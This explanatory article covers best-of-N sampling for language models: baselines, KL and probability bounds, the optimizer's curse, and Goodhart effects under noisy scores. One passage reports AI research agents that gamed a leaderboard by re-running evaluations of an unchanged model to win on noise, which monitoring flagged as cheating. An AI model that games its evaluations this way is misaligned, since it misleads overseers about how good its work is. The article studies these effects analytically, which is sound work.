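# Best-of-N sampling: choosing the highest-scoring of N candidate behaviours, compared with random generation

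## What is best-of-N sampling, and what does it mean to compare it with random behaviour?

Best-of-N sampling draws N candidate behaviours from a source, scores each one and keeps the highest scorer. The aim is to get better behaviour without altering the source. Researchers apply it mostly to language models, where it is also called "rejection sampling" or "reranking", and where the candidates are usually answers to a question or attempts at a programming task. It needs no extra training of the model, but it requires N times as much generation. The choice also depends entirely on the score, which is usually only a proxy for what people want.

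### The procedure and its terms

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, a paper of November 2026, has a formal definition that comes down to three steps, and a fourth deals with ties:

1. Draw N candidates independently from the same source.
2. Give each candidate a score.
3. Return the candidate with the highest score.
4. If several candidates share the highest score, pick one of them at random.

Ties are common enough to matter. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), a language model scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 distinct scores, so roughly two thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. If all N candidates tie, best-of-N is a random pick that took N times as much computation as necessary.

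The *generator* is the source of the behaviours, such as a language model or a simpler random process. A *candidate* is one behaviour drawn from it, such as an answer, a plan, a program or a whole trained model. Best-of-N sampling selects the candidate with the highest *proxy score*. The *observer* supplies that score, and can be a person, another model or a set of tests. The *true value* is how good the behaviour really is, by the standard the proxy was meant to measure. When N is 1, best-of-N sampling is just *random generation*, a single draw from the generator.

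People use a proxy score because the true value is hard to measure. OpenAI, which did much of the early work, gives "How helpful is this response?" and "How factually accurate is this claim?" as examples of what it would like to maximise. To answer either question properly, a person has to check carefully every time. So the company trains a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which response people would prefer, and uses its predictions as the score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, add that human preferences are noisy as well as expensive to collect, and that nobody has a simple algorithmic definition of truthfulness or safety to use instead.

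The usual concern about any such substitute is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Wang and colleagues describe one way this happens. A proxy compresses many qualities into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score, and selecting by that score then doesn't favour the proof.

### A reader who cannot rerun the analysis

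For example, an assistant has a dataset and a question about it, and writes eight reports, each from a fresh run of the analysis. A reader who has neither the data nor the time to rerun anything reads all eight and keeps the one that looks best.

Here the assistant is the generator, each report is a candidate, N is 8 and the reader is the observer. The proxy score is how good a report looks to that reader. The true value is whether the analysis was sound and the report describes it faithfully. Some features that make a report look good, such as a clear account of the method or totals that add up, go along with soundness. A confident tone and a tidy result may not, and the reader can judge only from the report.

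Automated systems can put a model in much the same position. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) includes instructions for a model that must choose exactly one of several anonymous candidates. The researchers ask it to judge correctness and concrete evidence, and to ignore length and confidence. They also warn it that it has no browsing tools and cannot verify sources or, for programming tasks, that it cannot run the code or see the hidden tests.

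### Where the method came from

Two OpenAI projects did much to establish best-of-N sampling for language models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wanted to produce better summaries of Reddit posts. They paid people to compare pairs of summaries and trained a reward model on their choices. They then mainly used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the generator so that its outputs score higher. As a simple alternative, they left the generator unchanged, sampled N summaries and kept the one with the highest reward. They tried values of N up to 2,048, partly to compare different ways of scoring summaries. People judged summaries selected by ROUGE, an older automatic measure based on word overlap with a human-written summary, to be clearly worse than those selected by the reward model.

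The following year Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web, quote passages and write a paragraph-length answer with references. They generated 4, 16 or 64 answers per question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred the best of 64 to an answer from the same model without selection 68% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For a version trained by reinforcement learning against the same kind of reward model, the figure was 58%. One of several possible reasons they give for the gap is that the model visits many more websites in 64 attempts than in one, and the reward model chooses among the answers after the searching is done.

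### Three baselines

The 68% figure comes from comparing selection with a single draw from the same generator. This is the simplest baseline and the one "random generation" normally refers to. In the report case, it means asking for one report and keeping it.

Another baseline is a uniformly random pick among the N candidates. When every candidate comes from the same generator, this pick is still an ordinary draw, so on average it scores the same as generating a single candidate. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses the average score of the N candidates as its random baseline, which gives the expected score of such a pick without making one. The advantage of this baseline is that it shares a pool with selection, so a lucky batch of candidates helps both equally. The two baselines differ when the pool is mixed. Landesberg's main benchmark drew its four candidates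 from models of two sizes under different instructions, so a uniform pick there samples from a mixture that no single model would produce.

The *oracle*, at the other end, picks the candidate with the highest true value. For the reports, that would take someone who has the data, reruns all eight analyses and picks the soundest report. The oracle gives an upper bound for measuring selectors, but one can rarely deploy it, because anyone who had it would not need a proxy. Landesberg gives an example with four candidates whose true values are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. The oracle gets 0.90 and a random pick averages about 0.74, so any selector can add at most about 0.16.

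That suggests a natural yardstick, which Landesberg calls *recovery*:

recovery = (selected − random) / (oracle − random)

A score of zero means that the selector did no better than random choice, and a score of one means that it matched the oracle. The score can be negative if the selector tends to prefer the worse candidates.

All of this requires that the experimenter can see the true value while the selector can't, which is why so much of the evidence comes from programming, where researchers can hold tests back. (In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), for instance, a judge model without a reference answer scores 16 candidates for each of 120 coding problems, and hidden tests supply the truth.)

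*FunDM* (Panchal, 2026) uses 100 programming tasks with about eight recorded attempts at each. Picking an attempt at random solves 54.9 tasks on average. A language model that reads the attempts and picks the one it rates most likely to pass solves 74. The oracle solves all 100, but only because every task in the set had at least one passing attempt. The model therefore recovers about 42% of the gap between random choice and the oracle.

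Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) had no such guarantee in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*. They used the small model GPT-5.4 nano to generate candidates for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects. A single draw solved 67.0% of the tasks. Their selector, which uses model judgements to filter eight candidates and then compare them in pairs, solved 76.4%. An oracle solved 79.0%, so the selector recovered 78% of the oracle's gain over a single draw.

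The oracle is also limited by what the generator can produce. If each draw succeeds with probability q, at least one of N succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows unless q is zero, in which case it stays at zero. Going from 8 candidates to 16 raised Sunkaraneni and colleagues' oracle only from 79.0% to 79.2%. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that repeated sampling makes it more likely that a correct candidate is available, but does not ensure that it is selected.

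### Random according to what?

"Random" always means random according to some generator, and the choice of generator matters a great deal. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A random draw from the model follows these probabilities, so it is very different from random typing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a process that picked every token uniformly would produce any particular 48-token summary less than once in 10^225 tries. By contrast, one random draw per fault from GPT-5.4 nano repairs two thirds of a set of real software faults, as noted above.

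"Random behaviour" can also mean several things when the candidates are actions. WebGPT's browser accepts a short list of commands, such as searching, following a link or quoting a passage, and treats anything else the model writes as an invalid action. Uniformly random text would almost never form a command. Uniformly random valid commands would move aimlessly between pages and occasionally quote something. Nakano and colleagues explain that even a language model trained only on ordinary text would fail, because it hasn't learned the command format, so they had to train it on recordings of people using the browser. One random sample from the trained model is a plausible research session that ends with an answer.

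Best-of-N sampling also depends on the *temperature*, which controls how closely a model sticks to its most likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the model takes the most likely token every time, so eight draws should give eight copies of the same report, and it makes no difference which one the reader chooses. Stiennon and colleagues drew their best-of-N candidates at a temperature of 0.7, and Nakano and colleagues used 0.8.

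A claim that best-of-N is better or worse than random behaviour is incomplete unless it specifies the generator. In most best-of-N experiments, the random baseline is a single answer from a fairly competent system, though the word "random" may suggest aimless behaviour.

### Who does the choosing in 2026

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe the method as widely used in practice. It is useful in programming because developers need a way to choose among several attempts. Researchers often credit a coding system with success if any one of its attempts works, but a developer normally applies only one patch, as *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (2026) notes.

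Sometimes a person chooses the best candidate. OpenAI's coding tool Codex can produce several responses to one task and let the user pick, according to a company announcement quoted in *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*. In a July blog post, *PatchFusion and the Pass@k-to-Pass@1 Problem*, Vaughan (2026) reports that Codex allowed up to four attempts and that users still had to choose between them manually. In other cases a model chooses. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) says that many evaluation and deployment pipelines generate several runs of an AI agent and keep the one that a judge model scores highest. Other systems combine a judge model with other checks. The open-source tool Bernstein runs several coding agents in parallel and adds only the highest-scoring result to the codebase. Its documentation page, *Best-of-N delegation*, describes a score based on tests, automatic style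 checks, the size of the change and a judge model's marks.

These observers differ in how easily a bad candidate can satisfy them. A proof checker is at one extreme. It is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, so a wrong proof fails however well it reads. On miniF2F-hard, a benchmark of formal proofs, Sunkaraneni and colleagues found that one draw succeeded 19.5% of the time, their selector 25.0% (a gain that could still be chance, at p = 0.064) and the oracle 32.3%. But for formal proofs the oracle is available in practice, because one can run the checker on every candidate and keep one that passes. As they observe, direct verification can make a learned judge unnecessary. The checker can't determine whether the formal statement captures what the mathematician had in mind.

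Tests are somewhere in the middle, since a program can pass all of them and still be wrong. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) gives an example from a search over several rounds rather than plain best-of-N. The task was to merge intervals that touch. The winning program also merged intervals that don't touch, turning (1, 2) and (3, 4) into (1, 4). The visible tests only tried a pair that did touch, so they couldn't catch the error. A judge model read the code, found the faulty line and cited it as the reason for a perfect score. In that run, 90 of the 96 candidates had a gap between their score and their correctness, and all of them passed every visible test.

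The reader of the eight reports has no checker and no tests. They could ask for references or for the code behind each figure, which would help somewhat, because checking whether a source supports a claim is easier than establishing the claim from scratch. WebGPT collected references for this reason, but Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure gave the model an incentive to cherry-pick references its judges would find convincing, whether or not those references fairly reflected the evidence.

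## How far does keeping the best of N move behaviour away from a random draw?

The distance depends on how it is measured. On average, the best of 16 candidates scores higher than 94% of what the generator produces, but choosing it can make any kind of behaviour at most 16 times as common as under random generation. Both facts follow from simple probability and hold however good or bad the score is.

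### The winner's rank

Each possible candidate has a rank F between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the generator's draws that score lower. A candidate with F = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of draws. If no two candidates tie, the rank of a single random draw is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and best-of-N keeps the draw with the highest of N such ranks.

For a particular candidate y to win, one of the N draws has to produce y and the other N − 1 all have to score lower. Any of the N draws could be the one that produces it, and each of the others scores lower with probability F(y). Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, give the result as

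winner's density at y = N × F(y)^(N−1) × generator's density at y

(A density is the continuous counterpart of a probability. There are so many possible texts, each so improbable, that the difference rarely matters.)

Keeping the best of N multiplies each candidate's probability by N × F^(N−1), where F is the candidate's rank on a scale from 0 (lowest score) to 1 (highest). If a reader chooses the best of eight reports, the multiplier is 8 at the top of the scale. At the middle it is 8 × 0.5^7, or 1/16, so a median report becomes sixteen times rarer. Reports ranked above about 0.74 become more likely than in a random draw, and those ranked below it become less likely.

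The best of N candidates outscores a new random draw with probability N/(N+1). This *win rate* is 67% for N = 2, 80% for N = 4 and 94% for N = 16. The formula holds because the N candidates and the new draw are all equally likely to score highest, so the new draw beats the winner with probability 1/(N+1). The win rate also equals the winner's average rank, measured as the fraction of random draws it outscores.

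This win rate is measured by the proxy score and follows mathematically from choosing the highest scorer. The reward model that chose the best of 64 WebGPT answers had to score it above a fresh answer about 98.5% of the time. People preferred it 68% of the time, and only that figure is evidence about quality.

### The distance in nats

The KL divergence is the usual measure of how far selection has moved the distribution. It is the logarithm of that multiplier, averaged over winners. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.7.

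The logarithm of N × F^(N−1) is log N + (N − 1) log F, so the only thing left to find is the average of log F for the winner. For a single random draw, −log F behaves like the lifetime of a light bulb that fails at random after one year on average. The winner has the highest F and so the smallest −log F, which corresponds to the first failure among N bulbs. That comes after 1/N years on average. Hence

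KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

This gives 1.8 nats at N = 16, 5.9 at N = 1,000 and about 10 at N = 60,000.

The divergence grows slowly because the draws are independent. The thousandth candidate doesn't build on the first 999, and doubling the number of candidates adds at most 0.7 nats. OpenAI offers a rough way to estimate the divergence. Keeping only the draws that fall in some set gives a divergence equal to the negative logarithm of the set's probability, so keeping only the top 1/N of draws would give log N. Best-of-N is a little less strict, and its divergence is nearly one nat lower. The best of 1,000 is about as far from the generator as a rule that keeps only the top 1/368 of draws.

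That is a short distance in the space of possible texts. Suppose the generator writes a particular answer once in 10^30 tries. Making it always give that answer would take 69 nats, and best-of-N would need something like 10^30 draws to produce it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes best-of-N as searching "very locally" around the starting model. Its experiments ran best-of-N at N = 60,000, but OpenAI considers the logarithmic growth of distance with N the method's main limitation, since reinforcement learning routinely reaches 10 nats.

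The winner can look very different from a typical draw even when the KL is small. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) also bounds the *total variation distance*, the largest change that selection makes to the probability of any event. At N = 16 it is 0.78 out of a possible 1. The probability that changes most is that of landing in the top 17% of the generator's output, which is 17% for a random draw and 95% for the winner. KL can also fail to reflect changes that people would notice at once. Gui and colleagues trained models by several methods and found large differences in answer length that did not show up in the estimated KL. More generally, Gao and colleagues point out that a small but well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

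### When the generator repeats itself

For several years researchers, including Gao and colleagues, used log N − (N − 1)/N as the exact KL of best-of-N. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. The derivation above assumes that no candidate turns up twice, but a real generator has a finite set of outputs, and for some prompts a very small one, so candidates can repeat.

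If different outputs have different scores, the exact probability that y wins is

(share of draws scoring y's score or lower)^N − (share scoring strictly lower)^N

The first term is the chance that no draw beats y, and the second removes the cases in which y never appeared.

Their first example is a generator that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 1 has the higher score. The best of N is 1 unless every draw was 0, which happens with probability 1/2^N. After a handful of draws the best is almost always 1, so the KL levels off at log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing and has already reached 1.8 at N = 16. The win rate levels off at 0.75, because half of all fresh draws are also 1 and each tie counts as half a win. N/(N+1), like the KL formula, is therefore only an upper bound.

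The size of the formula's error depends on how likely the generator is to repeat itself. If no output has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula overstates the KL by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. The error is negligible for eight long reports, but not for a short factual question. When they asked Gemma 9B "What is the capital of France?" and scored each answer by its likelihood under the model itself, the formula noticeably overstated the KL even at an N of about 20. For such cases they propose an estimate based on the probability ε that the generator assigned to the selected output. This estimate stays close to the standard formula while Nε is small and approaches log(1/ε) when Nε is large.

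Coarse scores have a similar effect, even if the texts all differ. Mroueh proves that the formula remains an upper bound when many outputs share a score. Suppose a judge model gives its top mark to 10% of draws and ties are broken at random. Once N is large enough that some candidate nearly always gets the top mark, the winner is a random draw from that 10%, and the KL levels off at log 10, or 2.3 nats. With a pass-or-fail test suite that two thirds of draws pass, it levels off at 0.4 nats.

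But the KL can start rising again after a plateau. Another of Beirami and colleagues' examples has four common outputs and a fifth that has the highest score but appears only once in 10,000 draws. The KL stays near log 4, about 1.4 nats, over a wide range of N, then starts climbing towards 9.2 nats as N approaches 10,000. Someone who tested this system only up to N = 100 would see a stable distribution and almost no sign of the output that is eventually chosen nearly every time.

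### A ceiling on rare behaviour

For safety, the most useful result is a bound on exactly this kind of takeover. Let p be the probability that one random draw shows some kind of behaviour, such as a fabricated result. The winner can only be of that kind if at least one of the N candidates is. All N avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N, so

P(winner is of that kind) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ Np

The second inequality holds because the chance that at least one of N things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Selection can only promote what the generator already produces, and because the proof doesn't use the score, the bound holds even with ties, repeated outputs or an observer actively looking for the worst candidate.

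If a behaviour has a probability p of one in a million in a random draw, the best of 16 shows it at most 16 times in a million. At p = 1%, the maximum for N = 16 is 15%. The bound is weak once N reaches 1/p. For example, a behaviour with p = 1/1,000 can appear in up to 63% of winners at N = 1,000. The minimum is p^N, because the winner must show the behaviour if all N candidates do. At p = 50% and N = 16, the possible range runs from about 1 in 65,000 to all but about 1 in 65,000. Where the rate falls within the range depends on how the score ranks that kind of behaviour.

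Best-of-N never makes any behaviour more than N times as likely, which is a much stronger guarantee than one based on KL. The best of 16 has a KL of at most 1.8 nats, but a different procedure with the same KL could raise a one-in-a-million behaviour to about 16% of outputs, because KL is an average and permits a large increase in one rare behaviour. Sriraman and Block use the factor-of-N limit to bound the damage from a faulty score. If the score misranks a small share of random pairs, it misranks at most N times that share when one member of the pair is a best-of-N winner.

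A tester can also use the bound to work out how much evidence to collect. If 3,000 single draws show no fabrication, that supports, with 95% confidence, a rate below about 1 in 1,000 per draw, and so below about 16 in 1,000 for the best of 16. Showing that the winner's rate is below 1 in 1,000 by this route takes 48,000 single draws without a fabrication. Testing 3,000 winners directly also takes 48,000 draws, since each winner is chosen from 16, but the tester has only 3,000 reports to inspect. However, the direct test covers only the observer who chose the winners, while the single-draw test covers any observer.

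All this applies to one round of selection from a fixed generator. If a system keeps the best of 16, generates 16 variations on it and repeats, the increases in probability from each round can multiply. Six such rounds use 96 draws and could in principle make a behaviour up to 16^6 (about 17 million) times as likely as it would be if each pick were random. A single round of 96 draws can make it at most 96 times as likely.

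The same ceiling applies to good behaviour, and it is the formula that limited the oracle's success rate. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, make this precise with a quantity they call *coverage*. It is an answer's desired probability divided by its probability under the generator, averaged over the answers one would like to get. For a single desired answer that the generator produces with probability q, coverage equals 1/q. They prove that with an imperfect score, poor coverage limits what any selection method can guarantee, however many draws it uses. A perfect score removes that limit, but selection can still need many draws. Sriraman and Block construct cases with a perfect score in which matching a target that makes some outputs M times as common takes on the order of M draws, up to logarithmic factors.

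### How much higher the best score is

Rank has the advantage of not depending on how the scores are distributed, while the size of the improvement does. If scores follow a normal distribution, the winner's expected score, in standard deviations above the generator's average, is as follows.

| N | KL formula (nats) | Expected best score | Mroueh's upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
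| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 4.27 | 4.47 |

If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten draws scores on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Drawing 90 more raises that by 0.97, and another 900 by only 0.73. These diminishing gains are probably why so many practical systems stop at a handful of candidates.

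The last column comes from a general result in Mroueh's paper. If the generator's scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no method can raise the average score by more than σ × √(2 × KL). For normal scores, best-of-N comes within about 10% of that limit at every N in the table. Gains can exceed the limit only if the scores have heavier tails, meaning more frequent extreme values, and large N then brings bigger gains.

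A standard deviation here is the spread of the generator's own scores on a given prompt, so the same gain in standard deviations can be a large or small gain in marks. If a reader's marks for the generator's reports average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, the best of eight should get about 74. If the generator writes nearly the same report every time and the standard deviation is 1, the best of eight should get about 61.

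### Reusing one pool for every N

Researchers usually want to know how the true value of the winner changes as N grows. OpenAI describes a way to estimate this from one pool of M candidates, by averaging the true value of the winner over every possible subset of size N. This takes fewer draws than running best-of-N many times for each N, because each of those runs uses N draws to produce one number.

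Nobody has to go through the subsets one by one. Sort the pool by proxy score from worst to best. The candidate in position i wins exactly those subsets in which the other N − 1 members come from the i − 1 candidates below it. Its share of the wins is therefore

C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With a pool of eight reports and N = 4 there are 70 subsets. The top report wins 35 of them, the second 20, the third 10, the fourth 4 and the fifth 1. The bottom three can never win. Multiplying each report's true value by its share and adding up gives an unbiased estimate for best-of-4, and the same eight reports also serve for every other N up to 8. At N = 8 only one subset remains, so the estimate rests on a single report and is very noisy.

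Subsets work better here than sampling with replacement, which can pick the same candidate twice and so compare fewer than N distinct ones. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) describes both methods and notes that, on average, sampling with replacement can underestimate the expected maximum but never overestimates it. Gao and colleagues used subsets for all their curves between N = 1 and the largest N.

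Sorting software usually leaves tied candidates in their original order, which favours some of them. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) instead averages the weights within each tied group. This matters for judge models that use only a few distinct scores.

Shah and Li also warn against a more serious mistake, reporting the score that picked the winner as the winner's value. Many judge models give a different score each time they read the same answer. Suppose ten candidates are equally good and the judge's scores vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. The winning score will be about 7.7 points above the candidates' common average, entirely because of noise. Shah and Li recommend scoring every candidate several times and using separate scores for selection and evaluation. With three scores per candidate, one can select on the first two, evaluate the winner on the third, then rotate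 the roles and average the results. This gives an unbiased estimate for a selector that uses two scores. They prove that the same data cannot, in general, give an unbiased estimate for a selector that uses all three, but one fresh score of that selector's winner can. Even then, the estimate is of the judge's average score for the winner, which can still differ from the true value.

### How good is the trade?

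Best-of-N raises the win rate but also adds some KL. Gui and colleagues asked whether any other way of reweighting the generator's outputs could raise the win rate more for the same KL. The best possible reweighting multiplies each candidate's probability by e^(cF), where F is again its rank and the constant c sets the strength of the selection. Best-of-N uses F^(N−1) instead. The two curves have nearly the same shape near the top of the scale, where almost all winners are.

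Best-of-N's win rate is less than one percentage point below that of the optimal rule with the same KL. The gap is largest at N = 2, where best-of-N wins 66.7% of the time and the optimal rule would win about 67.6%, and it shrinks as N grows. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) reaches a related conclusion about the score itself: as the KL budget grows, the best of e^budget draws becomes equivalent to the optimal rule for that budget.

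Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-N with drawing repeatedly until a candidate's score passes a fixed threshold. To match the 94% win rate of the best of 16, the threshold method has to move 2.1 nats from random generation instead of 1.8, but it needs only 8.5 draws on average instead of 16. Which method is better depends on whether it matters more to limit drift or computation.

A method can be nearly optimal in win rate but fall well short of the best possible average score, because win rate ignores the margin of victory. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three possible outputs. They have probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820, so only the rarest has a high score. At N = 10, best-of-N has an average score of 0.42, while the best rule with the same KL, about 1.2 nats, would average 0.53. Much of best-of-N's KL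 comes from making the middle output more likely, because the method uses only the ranking of the scores and not the gaps between them. It doesn't get close to the optimum until N is around 50.

Whether ignoring the margin between scores is a defect depends on where the scores come from. Gui and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on pairwise choices only really determines an order. Any stretching of its scale that keeps the order would fit the same choices, so there may be no meaningful margin to ignore. If the score is a quantity such as the number of tests passed or money saved, the margin is real, and a softened rule that uses it can do better for the same KL.

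## What does selection reward when the score is imperfect, and when do more samples hurt?

Choosing the highest-scoring candidate selects for both real quality and scoring errors in the candidate's favour. More samples keep improving the winner, though by less than its score suggests, unless the very highest scores come mostly from error. In that case, more samples start to hurt. This happens when some candidates are much harder to judge than others, or when the score stops tracking quality in unusual candidates.

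### True value plus error

Suppose each candidate's score is its true value plus an error:

score = true value + error

Even when scoring errors average zero and are independent of the candidates' true values, the winner's error is positive on average, because a positive error makes a candidate more likely to win. For example, if a reader picks the report that seems best out of eight, it is probably not as good as it seems.

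When both parts follow normal distributions, Gao and colleagues prove that a candidate with a given score has an expected true value of

average + (score − average) × value variance / (value variance + error variance)

Suppose the true value and the error each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The scores then have a variance of 2, so their standard deviation is 1.41. The best of 100 normal draws is about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is 3.55. Half of that is true value (1.77) and half is error.

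With a less reliable observer, whose error variance is 4, the winner's expected score rises to 5.61, but its expected true value falls to 1.12 because only a fifth of that score reflects true value. About 11% of these winners are worse than the generator's average.

In the normal case, the winner's expected gain is the oracle's gain multiplied by the correlation between score and true value. This correlation, 0.71 in the first example and 0.45 in the second, is therefore the selector's recovery, and it is the same for every N. A less reliable score needs more samples to reach the same expected gain. With a correlation of 0.71, the best of 100 is on average only as good as the best of 16 chosen by a perfect score. With 0.45, it falls between the best of 4 and the best of 5.

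### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts know this effect from choosing investments and projects. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to get less than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. If three options are all worth zero and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the average gap is about 2, according to the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

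The disappointment shrinks when the options really differ, because the winner is then more likely to have won on merit. In their *Correction to* the paper (2007), Smith and Winkler give figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. At a spacing of one standard deviation of the error, the best option wins 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. At a spacing of three, it wins 98% of the time and the disappointment is 0.07. (They had originally published 0.22 instead of 0.54, because of a mistake in their simulation.)

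Choosing the top scorer may be sensible even so. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the problem is the overly optimistic estimate, not the decision. If all the scores are equally reliable, the top scorer is still the best bet, but it is a mistake to expect it to be as good as its score. Similarly, in the "winner's curse" in bidding, a firm that wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost.

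In the extreme case, every candidate is equally good and their scores differ only because of error. Some AI agents in an Anthropic research project deliberately created this situation. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 that invented training methods to reduce faults such as deception and flattery in small language models. An evaluator scored each resulting model on several benchmarks, and a leaderboard ranked the methods.

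The researchers' monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had run the same model through the evaluation again, hoping that noise would raise the score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one re-run reached the top three of its leaderboard, and that was for a method that already worked well. None of the flagged attempts was among the methods the researchers reported.

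Re-running an evaluation and keeping the best score is best-of-N applied to the scorer, and it raises that score without changing the model. The honest entries had a milder version of this problem because, as Chen and colleagues note, a leaderboard's top score is the best of roughly 150 noisy evaluations and so is biased upwards. A benchmark that the agents never saw provided an independent check, and the top method beat the untrained model on it for all ten faults.

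### How more samples can make the winner worse

None of this makes extra samples harmful. In the normal case, the expected true value is a fixed fraction of the score, so a larger N raises both on average, although it also widens the gap between them.

That result relies on every score being equally reliable. A comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and has an exact label. The other nine hold 45 each, but each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. When the commenter generated the labels, the highest was 60, so choosing the box with the highest label would have yielded 45 coins instead of 50.

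When scores are more reliable for some candidates than for others, the winner can get worse as N grows. Suppose a reader scores 99% of reports exactly right. The other 1% use a technique the reader can't follow, so their scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 10, while the true values have a standard deviation of 1. A pool of ten reports probably contains none of these, but a pool of a thousand contains about ten. One of those ten nearly always gets the top score, although on average they are no better than the rest.

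The table gives the winner's expected true value in this example and in the earlier ones.

| N | Perfect score | Error variance 1 | Error variance 4 | Exact for 99%, very noisy for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.69 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.12 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.45 | 0.2 |

In the last column, the true value peaks at about 1.85, near N = 45. By N = 1,000 most of the benefit is gone, even though the reader scores 99% of reports perfectly and the errors on the other 1% are as likely to be too low as too high.

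Rare, very large errors are typical of a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Financial returns are a standard example. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how the average true value of candidates scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises, assuming that the errors are independent of the true values. If the errors have a heavy tail and the true values a sufficiently lighter one, the average falls back to that of a random draw. The average grows without limit if the errors have a light tail, like that of a normal distribution, and the true value has no upper limit.

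These results also apply to best-of-N, because the winner is a random draw from all possible behaviours that score above the runner-up. The runner-up's score acts as the threshold, and it rises as N grows.

How strongly selection favours better candidates depends on the tail of the error distribution. An average candidate, with a true value of 0, needs an error of more than 10 to score above 10, while a candidate whose true value is one point higher needs an error of more than 9. If the errors follow a standard normal distribution, the better candidate is about 15,000 times as likely to score above 10. If the chance of an error above x is instead 1/x³, it is only 1.37 times as likely, and for a score above 100 the ratio falls to 1.03, so true value hardly affects which candidate is selected.

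Heavy-tailed errors can also make the highest-scoring candidates worse than those just below them. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect for normal errors. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true value's, the score and the true value are negatively correlated among the top scores.

These theorems describe the limit as N grows, and the limiting behaviour can appear only at very large N. The errors in the 99% example are a mixture of zeros and normal draws, so their tail is formally light. The winner's expected true value would eventually rise again as N grew, but with a billion reports it would still be only about 0.5.

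Light tails don't help if the errors depend on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the observer scores very good and very bad candidates exactly, but makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on any candidate within one standard deviation of the average. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but a score above 6 is more than a million times as likely to come from a middling candidate as from a truly outstanding one. As the threshold rises, the average true value of candidates scoring above it returns to that of a random draw. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a general classification that doesn't assume independence.

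Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two openly available reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, but its results on strings of random tokens were less clear. The researchers then used an optimiser to search for strings with high scores. The best one it found scored 2.2, against an average of about 0.3, but the chat model would write that string roughly once in 10^582 tries, so no feasible best-of-N would find it. They conclude that the declines other researchers have observed probably come from errors that depend on the true value, though they can't rule out heavier tails in OpenAI's reward models, which they did not test.

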